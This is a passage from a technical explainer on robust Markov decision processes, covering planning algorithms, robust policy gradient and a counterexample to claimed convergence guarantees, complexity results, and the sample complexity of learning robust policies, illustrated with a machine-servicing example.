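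*Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (Wang, Ho and Petrik, 2022) shows that a robust MDP with a contamination set is equivalent to an ordinary MDP with a smaller discount factor, so it can be solved as one. The adversary always sends its share $c$ of the probability to the worst state, which adds the same constant to the value of every action in every state and so affects no decision. The ordinary MDP therefore uses the nominal model with discount factor $\gamma(1-c)$. Oddly, the smaller discount factor can discourage precautions. At a contamination rate of 0.2, the machine's owner plans with a discount factor of 0.72 and runs the machine without servicing, because the breakdowns that servicing would prevent lie in the future, which now counts for less.

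### Policy iteration and its cheaper versions

*Policy iteration* does more work on each policy but tries fewer of them. It computes the robust value of the current policy, switches to any actions that would do better against their own worst distributions, and repeats until no action improves. Under the starting policy, "always run", the machine's robust values are 54.2 when working and 28.8 when broken. Servicing today and running from then on would be worth 55.9, so the owner switches. The new policy has a robust value of 70.3 and no action improves on it, so the method stops after two evaluations, compared with 63 rounds before.

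Each policy evaluation takes more computation than in an ordinary MDP, though. Under a known kernel, a fixed policy's value is the solution to a system of linear equations, but finding its value under its worst-case kernel requires solving the adversary's own MDP. A linear programme can do this when linear inequalities describe the uncertainty set, but according to Ho and colleagues, it is so large that the method is practical only for small models.

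Trying to save computation by alternating between finding the worst kernel for the current policy and finding the best policy for that kernel can lead to a cycle. Suppose the owner runs the machine, and the adversary raises the breakdown probability for running to 0.2 but leaves the one for servicing at 0.02 because the owner never services. The owner then switches to servicing. The adversary responds by raising the probability for servicing to 0.04 and letting the one for running fall back to 0.1. Running is now worth 75.2 and servicing 70.3, so the owner switches back. Robust policy iteration avoids this cycle because its improvement step finds the worst distribution for every action, including those the current policy never takes.

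*Modified policy iteration* is a safer way to save computation in ordinary MDPs. It replaces each full policy evaluation with a few rounds of value updates for the fixed policy, and it usually outperforms both value iteration and policy iteration. Satia and Lave proposed a robust version in 1973, and White and Eldeib proposed another in 1994, but Kaufman and Schaefer cast doubt on both convergence guarantees in 2013. Rough evaluations, combined with alternating between maximising and minimising, can make the algorithm cycle forever, and Anne Condon had shown in 1993 that several natural variants do so on some inputs. Kaufman and Schaefer's own version converges, but only for sa-rectangular sets.

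Ho and colleagues introduced *partial policy iteration*, which also covers s-rectangular sets, where the best policy may have to randomise. It solves the adversary's MDP approximately, using any method for ordinary MDPs, and tightens the tolerance as the policies improve. Its guaranteed convergence rate is a factor of $\gamma$ per round, the same as for value iteration. In their experiments, it was several orders of magnitude faster than robust value iteration. They report larger speedups over value iteration with a general-purpose solver, but these also include the gain from their faster method for solving the inner problem.

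### Why there is no simple linear programme

An ordinary MDP can also be solved in one piece, as a linear programme. One minimises the sum of the values subject to

$$v(s)\ \ge\ r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\qquad\text{for every state and action.}$$

Any values that satisfy all these inequalities are at least as large as the optimal ones, so the smallest such values are optimal.

In a robust MDP, the right side contains the minimum over the permitted distributions, so the inequality only has to hold for one of them. A set defined by such either-or conditions is generally not convex. For the machine, the values 70.3 for working and 43.2 for broken satisfy the inequalities, since they are the solution. The absurd values 100 and 1,000 also satisfy them, because the adversary would prevent breakdowns if a broken machine were worth more than a working one. At the midpoint, the values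 are about 85.1 and 522. The adversary would again prevent breakdowns, so running the machine would be worth $10+0.9\times 85.1=86.6$ today, which violates the inequality because it exceeds 85.1.

Reversing the programme to maximise the values subject to upper limits doesn't help. Requiring the inequality to hold for every permitted distribution is convex, but it now has to hold for only one action in each state, and this choice between actions generally makes the problem nonconvex. A fixed policy removes the choice by specifying one action, or one mix of actions, in each state, so linear programming can evaluate a robust policy but not choose one.

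*On the convex formulations of robust Markov decision processes* (2022), by Grand-Clément and Petrik, gives a convex formulation of the problem. It adds an entropy term to smooth the robust Bellman operator, then replaces each value with an exponential of it, which makes the feasible set convex in the new variables. But the solution is accurate only if the smoothing is slight, and slight smoothing requires exponentials of large multiples of the values, so the coefficients become exponentially large. Ho and colleagues consider the formulation inefficient for now for this reason, but see value in it because it might lead to a proof that robust MDPs can be solved in polynomial time.

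### Robust policy gradient

The methods so far update every state in every round. *Policy gradient* methods instead adjust the action probabilities a little at a time in the direction that raises the return, and they can work with policies that a formula with few parameters describes. The robust version has two steps:

1. Find the worst-case kernel for the current policy.
2. Take a gradient step on the policy as if that kernel were the true one.

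The second step may look careless, since the adversary will react to the new policy. But where the worst-case kernel is unique, the reaction has no first-order effect on the return, for the same reason that moving slightly away from the top of a smooth hill hardly changes one's height. The gradient is therefore the ordinary one,

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial \pi(a\mid s)} = D(s)\,Q(s,a),$$

where $D(s)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to state $s$ and $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ there once and following the policy afterwards, both under the worst-case kernel.

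Suppose the machine's owner starts by running or servicing it with equal probability. In the worst case, this policy is worth 61.7, while running today is worth 60.8 and servicing today is worth 62.6. The machine spends about nine discounted days in the working state, so the return falls at a rate of 16 as the probability of running rises. One gradient step of size 0.01, followed by a projection that makes the probabilities sum to 1 again, lowers that probability from 0.5 to 0.42 and raises the robust value to 63.0. Under the nominal kernel, the gradient would very slightly favor running.

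Wang and colleagues built their method, DRPG, on these two steps. An inner loop looks for the worst-case kernel, to a tolerance that shrinks by at least the factor $\gamma$ each time, and an outer loop updates the policy. The inner loop can use value iteration or gradient steps on the kernel. For large models, they describe the kernel with a few parameters, using the exponential tilt form that the worst-case kernel takes for KL sets. On 50 randomly generated problems of each size, the gap between DRPG and robust value iteration shrank to zero, and on an inventory problem DRPG's worst-case cost was much lower than that of ordinary policy gradient.

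In *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Kumar and colleagues estimate that a generic method like this needs $S^4A^3\varepsilon^{-4}$ times as much computation per update as ordinary policy gradient. For 100 states and ten actions, that is a factor of $10^{11}$ before including the accuracy term $\varepsilon^{-4}$. They derive gradients that take less computation for s-rectangular sets defined by norms, though Ho and colleagues point out that the method solves a relaxed version of the problem. *A Single-Loop Robust Policy Gradient Method for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) instead reduces computation by updating the policy and kernel in a single loop, and reports faster and steadier convergence than with two loops.

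### When the gradient leads to the wrong policy

In an ordinary MDP where the process may start in any state, the gap between a policy's return and the best return is at most a constant times a measure of the gradient. This property, called *gradient dominance*, prevents a gradient method from getting stuck at a poor policy, because the gradient vanishes only at an optimal one.

Wang and colleagues claimed the same for robust MDPs with any compact uncertainty set, rectangular or not, given a way to compute the worst-case kernels. From this they concluded that DRPG comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in $O(\varepsilon^{-4})$ steps.

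Non-rectangular sets often make the best use of limited data. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, point out that the smallest confidence regions for large samples are ellipsoids that link the errors in different states. They supplied what had been missing, a way to find the worst-case kernel in such a set. One of their algorithms adds random noise to its search to escape local optima, and it eventually finds the worst-case kernel, but slowly. Another is fast but approximate, and its error grows the further the set is from rectangular. With these they claimed the first complete method for non-rectangular sets with a global guarantee, also in $\varepsilon^{-4}$ steps. They also criticised Wang and colleagues' proof for tacitly assuming that each policy has only finitely many worst-case kernels.

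*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with just two kernels. There are two ordinary states and a third that costs 1 to pass through, and the aim is to keep the cost low. Under the first kernel, action $a_1$ always leads to state 1. Action $a_2$ keeps the process in state 2 if it is already there, but from state 1 it leads through the costly state to state 2. Under the second kernel, states 1 and 2 swap roles.

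Always taking $a_1$ costs 0.1, all of it from the small chance of starting in the costly state. Always taking $a_2$ costs 0.505, but no small change to that policy lowers its worst-case cost. Suppose the policy takes $a_1$ with probability 0.01 in state 1. Under the first kernel, this delays reaching the costly state and saves about 0.0004. Under the second kernel, the process spends nearly all its time in state 1, and each $a_1$ sends it to state 2, from which it can return only by incurring the cost again. This raises the cost by about 0.07, so the worst case gets worse. Changing the policy in state 2 similarly raises the cost under the first kernel. Kitamura and colleagues prove that gradient descent started at this policy stays near it if the steps are small.

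At a policy with several worst-case kernels, the method may use the gradient from any of them, or a mixture. In the counterexample, the two gradients conflict, and mixing them gives no direction of improvement. Gradients can also conflict at an optimal policy, as one would expect. In the machine problem with a shared error budget, the best policy runs the machine with probability 1/6, and the gradients from the kernels tied for worst there point in opposite directions, one towards running the machine and one towards servicing it. In the counterexample, however, the conflict occurs at a policy that costs five times as much as the alternative.

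The paper also locates the mistakes in two earlier proofs. Wang and colleagues' proof bounds the gap to the optimum, which can't be negative, by a quantity that can't be positive, so the inequality can hold only where the policy is already optimal. Kitamura had published a similar claim with other coauthors in 2025, using a proof that replaced a minimum over a set with a minimum over all mixtures of the set's members. The two minimums can differ. For example, the smallest absolute value in the set $\{-1,1\}$ is 1, but the smallest among the mixtures is 0.

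Gradient dominance still holds under either of two conditions, again if the process may start in any state. The first is that each policy has a single worst-case kernel. The second is that one of each policy's worst-case kernels is worst for every action at once, so some direction improves the policy under all of them.

| Uncertainty | Does gradient dominance hold? |
|---|---|
| sa-rectangular set | Yes |
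| Factor (r-rectangular) set | Yes |
| Any set, if a penalty on the adversary makes the worst-case kernel unique | Yes |
| Rewards only, with a known kernel | Yes |
| s-rectangular set | Unknown, but Kitamura and colleagues expect it to |
| Finite list of kernels | Not in general |
| sa-rectangular finite set of kernels with a linked list of possible cost functions | Not with a constant of practical size, unless P = NP |

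Wang and colleagues' theorem is false as stated, for compact sets in general, but its conclusion holds for sa-rectangular sets. For s-rectangular sets, the paper's main concern, no proof or counterexample is known. The paper's comparison with robust value iteration used only rectangular sets, so its results don't conflict with the theorem being false in general. The gap also affects *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a follow-up that claims global convergence for the softmax policies common in practice. It also leaves Kumar and colleagues' s-rectangular method without a settled guarantee of reaching the best policy.

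It is less clear whether the counterexample applies to the paper by Li and colleagues. Kitamura and colleagues list it among those that relied on the mistaken belief, but its algorithms for finding the worst kernel assume a convex set, and the counterexample's two kernels don't form one. If their mixtures are added, the process incurs the toll repeatedly under the even mixture, and always taking $a_2$ has a cost of at least 3.17. The two original kernels are then no longer the worst cases, so the counterexample doesn't carry over directly. The claim for convex non-rectangular sets is better described as unproven than as refuted.

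An efficient algorithm for the general case is unlikely. Kitamura and colleagues prove that with a finite list of kernels it is NP-hard to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best for any $\varepsilon$ below $0.5\gamma^3/(1-\gamma)$. With costs between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, total costs range from 0 to 10, and it is NP-hard even to get within 3.6 of the best. This extends Li's hardness result for such lists, which concerned finding the best policy, to approximate answers. The last row of the table matters for planning under several robust constraints, such as limits on both cost and risk, where it is NP-hard even to decide whether any policy meets them all.

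Where the guarantee holds, it is weak, because the number of steps that Kitamura and colleagues derive grows with $(1-\gamma)^{-18}$ and $\varepsilon^{-4}$. For two states, two actions and $\gamma=0.9$, the expression is about $10^{21}$ even at $\varepsilon=1$. Value or policy iteration is the better choice for a model small enough to list in a table.

### How hard exact planning is

For a fixed discount factor, value iteration gets within any chosen accuracy of the robust optimum in polynomial time if the uncertainty set is rectangular and reasonably simple. Exact answers are harder to find. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, studies the problem of deciding whether some policy has a robust value above a given threshold when linear inequalities describe the uncertainty set. For sa-rectangular sets, a linear programme of polynomial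 size evaluates a policy exactly, so a proposed policy can be checked in polynomial time and the threshold problem is in NP. Policy iteration also finds the exact optimum in polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed.

No polynomial-time algorithm is known when the discount factor is part of the input and may be very close to 1. Pérez shows that such an algorithm would also solve *parity games* in polynomial time, which nobody has managed to do in decades of trying. In these games, two players move a token around a graph, and the largest number it passes infinitely often decides the winner. The known upper bound is even weaker for s-rectangular sets, where a computer can solve the problem with polynomial memory but perhaps not in polynomial time.

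*Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that policy iteration is *strongly polynomial* at a fixed discount factor for $L_\infty$ uncertainty sets, which limit the change in each single probability. This means that the number of arithmetic operations is bounded by a polynomial in the number of states and actions, however many digits the probabilities have. Policy iteration was already known to be strongly polynomial for turn-based stochastic games, but translating a robust MDP into such a game makes each corner of the uncertainty set a separate move for the adversary, and there can be far too many corners. With 20 equally likely next states and a small radius, an $L_\infty$ set has 184,756 corners for every state-action pair, since the adversary can raise any ten probabilities and lower the other ten.

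The number of corners also matters in practice. *Quantitative Analysis of $\omega$-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) compared policy iteration that works directly on the inequalities with an explicit translation into a game. The objective was the probability of meeting a logical requirement, such as never entering an unsafe state. The direct method scaled much better on random models and an inventory problem, where the number of possible next states grows with the model. The translation was faster on Frozen Lake, a grid puzzle in which each move has only a few possible results.

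### Long-run average reward

Some systems run for so long that discounting seems arbitrary, and their owners care about the average reward per day, called the *gain*. If the owner always takes the same action, the machine's gain is $(r-20p)/(1+p)$. Servicing gives a gain of 7.45 under the nominal model and 6.92 in the worst case, while running gives 7.27 and 5. Servicing is now better even without uncertainty, because breakdowns in the distant future are not discounted.

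Without a discount factor the Bellman operator is no longer a contraction, and total rewards grow without limit. The usual remedy is to separate the gain $\rho$ from a relative value $h(s)$, or *bias*, that records how much better it is to start in one state than in another:

$$\rho+h(s)=\max_a\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s')\Big].$$

For the machine, $\rho=6.92$ and a working machine is worth 26.9 more than a broken one.

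This equation assumes that the gain is the same from every starting state, which can fail if the process can get stuck in different parts of the model. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wang and Atia, 2026) treats that case for sa-rectangular sets. In its equations, the adversary picks distributions that minimise the future gain, and the controller picks actions that maximise this minimum. Rewards and biases matter only among the choices that tie, because over a long enough horizon any difference in gain outweighs a bounded difference in bias.

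The gain can also be discontinuous in the transition probabilities. Suppose a state with reward 0 leads, with probability $q$ at each step, to a state that gives reward 1 forever. The gain is 1 if $q$ is one in a million and 0 if $q$ is zero. The robust gain may therefore depend entirely on whether the radius is large enough for the adversary to rule out a transition, whereas such a small change in $q$ would hardly matter in a discounted problem.

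For every sa-rectangular compact set, one deterministic stationary policy still achieves the best robust gain from all starting states, even against an adversary that responds to the whole history. The discounted problem also approximates this gain. For the machine, $(1-\gamma)$ times the robust value is 7.03 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 6.93 at $\gamma=0.99$. However, there may be no single kernel that is exactly worst from every state, only kernels that come arbitrarily close. The gain-and-bias equations have a finite solution whenever linear inequalities describe the set, but for curved sets such as KL and chi-square balls, a finite solution requires further conditions.

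When a finite solution exists, Wang and Atia use Halpern iteration, which mixes each update with the starting values, to find an optimal policy without discounting. The policy is exactly optimal after a finite number of iterations, but that number depends on the model, and they construct examples in which the gain estimates converge arbitrarily slowly.

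## Learning a robust policy from samples

Robust planning starts from a known nominal model, but a learner has only samples from that model, each recording which state followed an action. The learner must use these samples to find a policy that also does well under kernels that did not generate them. For example, the owner's records come from a machine that breaks down on 10% of days when run without servicing, but the owner wants a policy that still does well if the breakdown rate is 20%.

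Learning a robust policy does not require samples from kernels other than the nominal one, because the nominal model and the radius together determine the uncertainty set. The dual formulas for the inner problem contain only averages under the nominal distribution and, for some sets, the lowest value of any state. However, the estimated nominal distribution is slightly wrong, and the minimisation can enlarge the error.

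In most work on robust learning, the modeller fixes the radius of the uncertainty set in advance rather than computing it from the counts. The modeller chooses it to cover differences between the environment that supplied the data and the one where the policy will run, such as a simulator and a real robot. More data then improve the estimate of the set's centre but don't change its size.

The *sample complexity* of a method is the number of samples it needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose robust value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best from every state. It depends on how the samples are collected. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three settings. With a *generative model*, usually a simulator, the learner can sample a next state for any state and action, any number of times. In *offline* learning, it has a fixed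 dataset that another policy produced. In *online* learning, it acts in the environment and sees only the states it reaches.

### Estimating the model first

With a simulator, the obvious approach works well. The *plug-in* method draws $N$ next states for every state-action pair, builds the uncertainty set around the observed frequencies, and runs robust value iteration or any other sufficiently accurate planner. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this method for sa-rectangular sets and rewards between 0 and 1. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and a total variation radius of $\sigma$, the number of samples it needs is of the order

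$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}\,\varepsilon^2},\qquad\text{against}\qquad \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

for an ordinary MDP. Both rates leave out constants and logarithmic factors, as do all those below.

For 100 state-action pairs, $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=1$ and an uncertainty radius of $\sigma=0.5$, the robust rate gives 20,000 samples and the standard rate gives 100,000. Learning the robust policy therefore appears to take a fifth of the data. The two rates are equal when the radius is below $1-\gamma$ (0.1 here). The best earlier upper bound for total variation, from 2022, grew with the square of the number of states. For the same example, with 50 states and two actions, it gives 50 million samples.

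Shi and colleagues also prove that no method can have a better rate, but at this discount factor the proof covers only values of $\varepsilon$ below about 0.005, and the constant in the lower bound is around one in 100,000. The rates show how the number of samples needed grows with the horizon, the radius and the accuracy, but they are not a reliable basis for deciding how many to collect.

### Why total variation can make learning easier

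The saving arises because the adversary flattens the values. From any state, it can send a share $\sigma$ of the probability to the worst state. Let $V_{\max}$ and $V_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest robust values. The best state earns at most 1 today, so

$$V_{\max}\le 1+\gamma\big[(1-\sigma)V_{\max}+\sigma V_{\min}\big].$$

Subtracting $V_{\min}$ from both sides and rearranging shows that the range of values, $V_{\max}-V_{\min}$, is at most $1/(1-\gamma+\gamma\sigma)$. In the example this is 1.8, compared with up to 10 in an ordinary MDP. (Shi and colleagues prove a slightly looser version.)

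An error in the estimated probabilities does less harm if the next states have similar values. Under total variation, the error in one update is at most the distance between the true and estimated distributions times the range of values, a bound that *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses in its proofs. If these errors were as large as possible at every step, the number of samples would have to grow with the square of the range. But the random variation at the separate steps has to add up to the variation of the whole return, so it can't be at its maximum throughout. The number of samples per state-action pair is therefore only of the order

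$$N\approx\frac{\text{range}}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Putting in a range of $1/(1-\gamma)$ gives the ordinary rate, and $1/\sigma$ gives the robust one.

The advantage depends partly on measuring errors in absolute terms. An error of 1 is a tenth of the range in the ordinary problem but more than half of it in the robust one. To get within a tenth of the range, the robust problem needs about 500,000 samples and the ordinary one 100,000. A radius of 0.5 is also extreme, since it lets the adversary redirect half of all transitions. With longer horizons, the reduction in samples appears at smaller radii. At $\gamma=0.99$ and a radius of 0.1, the robust problem needs a tenth as many samples as the ordinary one.

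### Why chi-square and KL sets need more data

A chi-square set enlarges errors in the estimate. If the owner estimates a breakdown probability of $\hat p$, a radius of $\rho$ lets the adversary raise it to

$$\hat p+\sqrt{\rho\,\hat p(1-\hat p)}.$$

For servicing, a chi-square radius of 0.111 raises an estimated probability of 0.02 to a worst case of 0.067. If the owner's estimate is 0.03 instead, the worst case is 0.087, so an error of 0.01 in the estimate becomes an error of 0.02 in the worst case. A total variation set would have left the error at 0.01, because it adds the same amount to every estimate. Chen and colleagues explain the difference similarly, noting that the shape of a chi-square ball depends strongly on its centre, while that of a total variation ball hardly changes.

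The effect is greatest for rare events. With $N$ samples, the standard deviation of $\hat p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, which is small when $p$ is small. To first order, the standard deviation of the worst-case probability is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}+\frac{1-2p}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{N}},$$

and the second term remains however rare the event is. In the hardest ordinary problems, the events that matter have a probability of about $1-\gamma$, so the variance of their estimate is about $(1-\gamma)/N$. The second term contributes a variance of about $\rho/(4N)$. The ratio of the two is proportional to $\rho/(1-\gamma)$, which is also the extra factor in the best lower bound for chi-square sets.

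That lower bound, as Chen and colleagues give it, is the ordinary rate times $1+\sigma/(1-\gamma)$, where $\sigma$ is now the chi-square radius. The plug-in method achieves the ordinary rate times

$$1+\frac{\max\{\sqrt{\sigma},\sigma\}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The two bounds agree when the radius is below $(1-\gamma)^2$ or above 1, and in between they differ by at most a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. The 2023 upper bound was the ordinary rate times $(1+\sigma)/(1-\gamma)$, which was too high for small radii. The newer bound confirms that a robust problem with a tiny radius needs no more data than an ordinary one.

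For KL sets, the rate also depends on $p_\wedge$, the smallest non-zero probability in the nominal model. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, prove that for radii up to 1 the plug-in method needs at most the ordinary rate times

$$1+\min\Big\{e^{\sigma/p_\wedge},\ \frac{\sqrt{\sigma}}{p_\wedge},\ \frac{1}{p_\wedge}\Big\}+\frac{\sqrt{\sigma}}{1-\gamma}.$$

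The table applies these rates to the same example, with 100 state-action pairs, $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=1$, a radius of 0.5 and $p_\wedge=0.02$.

| Uncertainty set | Samples that suffice | Samples that any method needs |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary MDP) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Total variation | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Chi-square | 810,000 | 600,000 |
| KL | 4.3 million | 820,000 |

The best previous upper bound for KL gives 50 million. But a radius of 0.5 means something different in each row. If each radius is instead set to raise the machine's breakdown probability from 0.1 to 0.2, and the smallest probability is 0.1, the sufficient sample sizes are 100,000 for total variation, 430,000 for chi-square and about 470,000 for KL. The order stays the same, but the differences are much smaller.

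Learning with KL sets becomes easy again once the radius reaches $\ln(1/p_\wedge)$, which is 3.9 for $p_\wedge=0.02$. The adversary can then put all the probability on the worst possible next state, so the learner needs to know only which next states can occur. About $SA/p_\wedge$ samples are enough to see them all, which is 5,000 in the example, whatever the accuracy. Just below the threshold, the upper bound is about 55 million. The easier problem is not useful, however, because an owner who assumes that the machine is certain to break down tomorrow, serviced or not, has no reason to service it.

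Wang, Bastian and colleagues also list rates for other sets. Sets defined by general $L_p$ distances have the same form of rate as total variation. For contamination sets, the bound they quote grows with $(1-\gamma)^{-5}$, which gives 10 million samples in the example. But this probably says more about the method behind the bound than about the problem. Applying the ordinary rate to the equivalent ordinary MDP, with its smaller discount factor $\gamma(1-c)$ at contamination rate $c$, gives

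$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2(1-\gamma+\gamma c)\,\varepsilon^2},$$

or about 18,000 samples at $c=0.5$.

For the long-run average reward, *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that plug-in methods also reach the best possible rate with total variation sets and a simulator.

### Robust Q-learning

The plug-in method has to store an estimated probability for every possible transition. *Q-learning* is a *model-free* method, which means that it never estimates the kernel. It stores one number for each state-action pair, $Q(s,a)$, the estimated value of taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards. Each time it observes a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$, it moves that number a small step $\alpha$ towards the new evidence:

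$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)\big].$$

One next state may be quite unrepresentative, but the errors average out over many updates because the bracket has the right mean.

This property fails for the robust Bellman operator because of its minimum. With one sample, the estimated distribution puts all its probability on the state that happened to follow. KL and chi-square sets can't give probability to any other next state, so the adversary has no choice, and averaging many such updates gives the ordinary value. In the machine example with the chi-square radius of 0.111, the correct worst-case breakdown probability is 0.2. The table shows the average estimate when each update uses a batch of samples.

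| Samples per update | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimated worst case | 0.100 | 0.130 | 0.151 | 0.170 | 0.185 | 0.199 |

The estimate is too optimistic on average at every batch size, and more updates with the same batch size don't correct it. Total variation sets have a milder form of the same problem. In the three-state example from the discussion of the inner problem, the correct worst-case mean is 4.5, but one-sample updates average 5.2.

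That 5.2 is also the correct answer for a contamination set at rate 0.2, which explains why contamination sets suit Q-learning. One sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate of the nominal mean in their worst-case formula, and the learner can read the lowest value of any state from its own table. The robust update is then

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma(1-c)\max_b Q(s',b)+\gamma c\,\min_x\max_b Q(x,b)\big],$$

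which takes hardly more computation than the ordinary one.

For KL sets, one can remove the bias with *multilevel Monte Carlo*, a technique that estimates the corrections between successive batch sizes. Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning*, use it in three steps for every update:

1. Pick a random level $n$, where level $n$ has probability $g(1-g)^n$.
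2. Draw $2^{n+1}$ next states. Estimate the worst-case value from all of them, and subtract the average of the estimates from the two halves of the batch.
3. Divide this difference by the probability of level $n$, and add it to the value of one sampled next state.

Dividing by the probability compensates for how rarely the high levels occur, so the result is, on average, the one-sample estimate plus the corrections from one sample to two, from two to four, and so on without end. In the table, these terms are 0.100, 0.030, 0.021, 0.019 and further corrections, which sum to 0.2.

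The constant $g$ has to lie between 1/2 and 3/4. The expected number of samples per estimate is finite when $g$ is above 1/2 (it is six at $g=0.6$), and the variance is finite when $g$ is below 3/4. An earlier version of the method, by Liu and coauthors in 2022, took $g$ below 1/2, so a single update needed infinitely many samples on average.

Wang, Si and colleagues obtained the first finite sample bound for model-free robust learning. It grows with $p_\wedge^{-6}$, a factor of 16 billion when the smallest probability $p_\wedge$ is 0.02. *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2024) reduced the number of samples required by truncating the estimator, which caps the level but introduces a small bias. It also dropped the assumption, made in two earlier analyses, that the radius is small compared with $p_\wedge$, which limits the radius to roughly 0.02 in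 the same example. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025) adapts the truncated estimator to the long-run average reward, for both KL and chi-square sets.

The best model-free rate for KL in the comparison by Wang, Bastian and colleagues is $SA/(p_\wedge(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2)$. For the running example, this gives 500 million samples, over a hundred times as many as the plug-in method needs. Wang and colleagues expect their analysis to improve the model-free rates too, but for now someone with a simulator and enough memory should estimate the model.

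Another way to use samples is to imitate the adversary. *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (Wang, Gadot and colleagues, 2024) does this with EWoK, a method based on the fact that the worst-case kernel for a KL set is an exponential tilt of the nominal one. EWoK draws several next states from the nominal simulator and keeps one, chosen with probability proportional to $e^{-v(s')/\kappa}$. An ordinary learning algorithm then uses the chosen state as the actual next state. The constant $\kappa$ corresponds to the dual variable $\lambda$ in the KL dual, and a smaller $\kappa$ means a stronger adversary. Using one $\kappa$ everywhere gives each state-action pair a different radius, so the user doesn't control the uncertainty set directly.

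Alternating between exact policy evaluation and exact tilting of the kernel multiplies the distance to the policy's robust value by at most $\gamma$ each round. With finite batches the tilt is only approximate, and with a batch of one there is no tilt. In a small grid world with a cliff, EWoK combined with Q-learning found nearly the same policy as exact robust planning and kept away from the edge, while the policy that was optimal for the nominal kernel moved along it. The method also works with neural networks, but it needs an environment that can sample several next states from the same state, which a real machine can't do.

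### Learning from a fixed dataset

Someone with a fixed dataset can't collect more samples where they are scarce. The simplest condition on the dataset is *uniform coverage*, which requires every state-action pair to make up at least a share $\mu_{\min}$ of the records. Shi and colleagues show that their upper bounds then hold with $1/\mu_{\min}$ in place of $SA$. If the 100 pairs in the example are equally common, the bounds don't change. If the rarest pair makes up one record in 10,000, the total variation rate rises from 20,000 to 2 million, since the dataset must be large enough to contain about 200 records of that pair. If some pair never occurs, the bound gives no guarantee.

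This is a strict condition, because real records come from people who avoided bad actions. A weaker condition requires good coverage only of the pairs that the best robust policy would visit. A *coverage coefficient* measures how much more often that policy visits a pair than the pair appears in the data. In a robust problem, the policy's visits under other permitted kernels also matter, since they determine its robust value. For example, data from a machine that rarely broke down may cover a good policy's nominal behaviour well but contain little about repairs. For KL sets, *ORVIT* (2025) quotes an offline bound proportional to both such a coefficient and $e^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps, so the exponential factor is about 22,000 for ten steps.

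When there are too many states for a table, *fitted Q-iteration* predicts $Q(s,a)$ with a function instead. In each round, it computes a target $r+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)$ for every record and fits the function to these targets by regression. The robust version has the same bias as Q-learning, because most state-action pairs occur only once in the data.

*Robust fitted Q-iteration* avoids the bias by learning the dual variable, which for total variation is the single number $\eta$. Instead of maximising over $\eta$ for each pair separately, the method fits a second function, $\eta(s,a)$, that maximises the average of the dual expression over the whole dataset. For any given function, each record contributes an unbiased estimate to this average, so one next state per pair is enough. The method then uses the fitted $\eta$ to compute the robust targets

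$$r+\gamma\big[\min\{v(s'),\eta(s,a)\}-\tau\,\big(\eta(s,a)-\min_x v(x)\big)\big],\qquad v(x)=\max_b Q(x,b),$$

where $\tau$ is the total variation radius, and fits $Q$ to them as usual.

This works only if the second function is simple enough, because a function that could give every record its own $\eta$ would reproduce the optimistic one-sample estimates. The function must also be flexible enough to come close to the right $\eta$, and the data must still cover the relevant states. Searching an enormous state space for the lowest value of any state is infeasible, so the usual approach is to assume a known state of total failure whose value is zero.

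### Learning while operating

A learner that acts in the real environment has to choose actions that produce useful data. Even perfect exploration may not be enough, because the worst-case kernel can lead to states that the learner never reaches in the nominal environment.

Suppose the machine's room never floods in the nominal environment, but a total variation radius of 0.1 lets the adversary flood it. A normal day earns 1 and a flooded day earns 0. During a flood the owner can turn one of two valves. Nominally, one drains the room by the next day and the other does nothing. At $\gamma=0.9$, the robust value of a normal day is 9.1 if the owner always turns the right valve, 5.3 if the owner always turns the wrong one, and 8.5 if the owner tosses a coin each day. However long the owner runs the machine, the room never floods, so two environments that differ only in which valve works produce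 the same data. No algorithm can therefore guarantee a stationary policy within 0.5 of the best in both. A simulator would solve the problem, because the owner could start it in the flooded state and try both valves.

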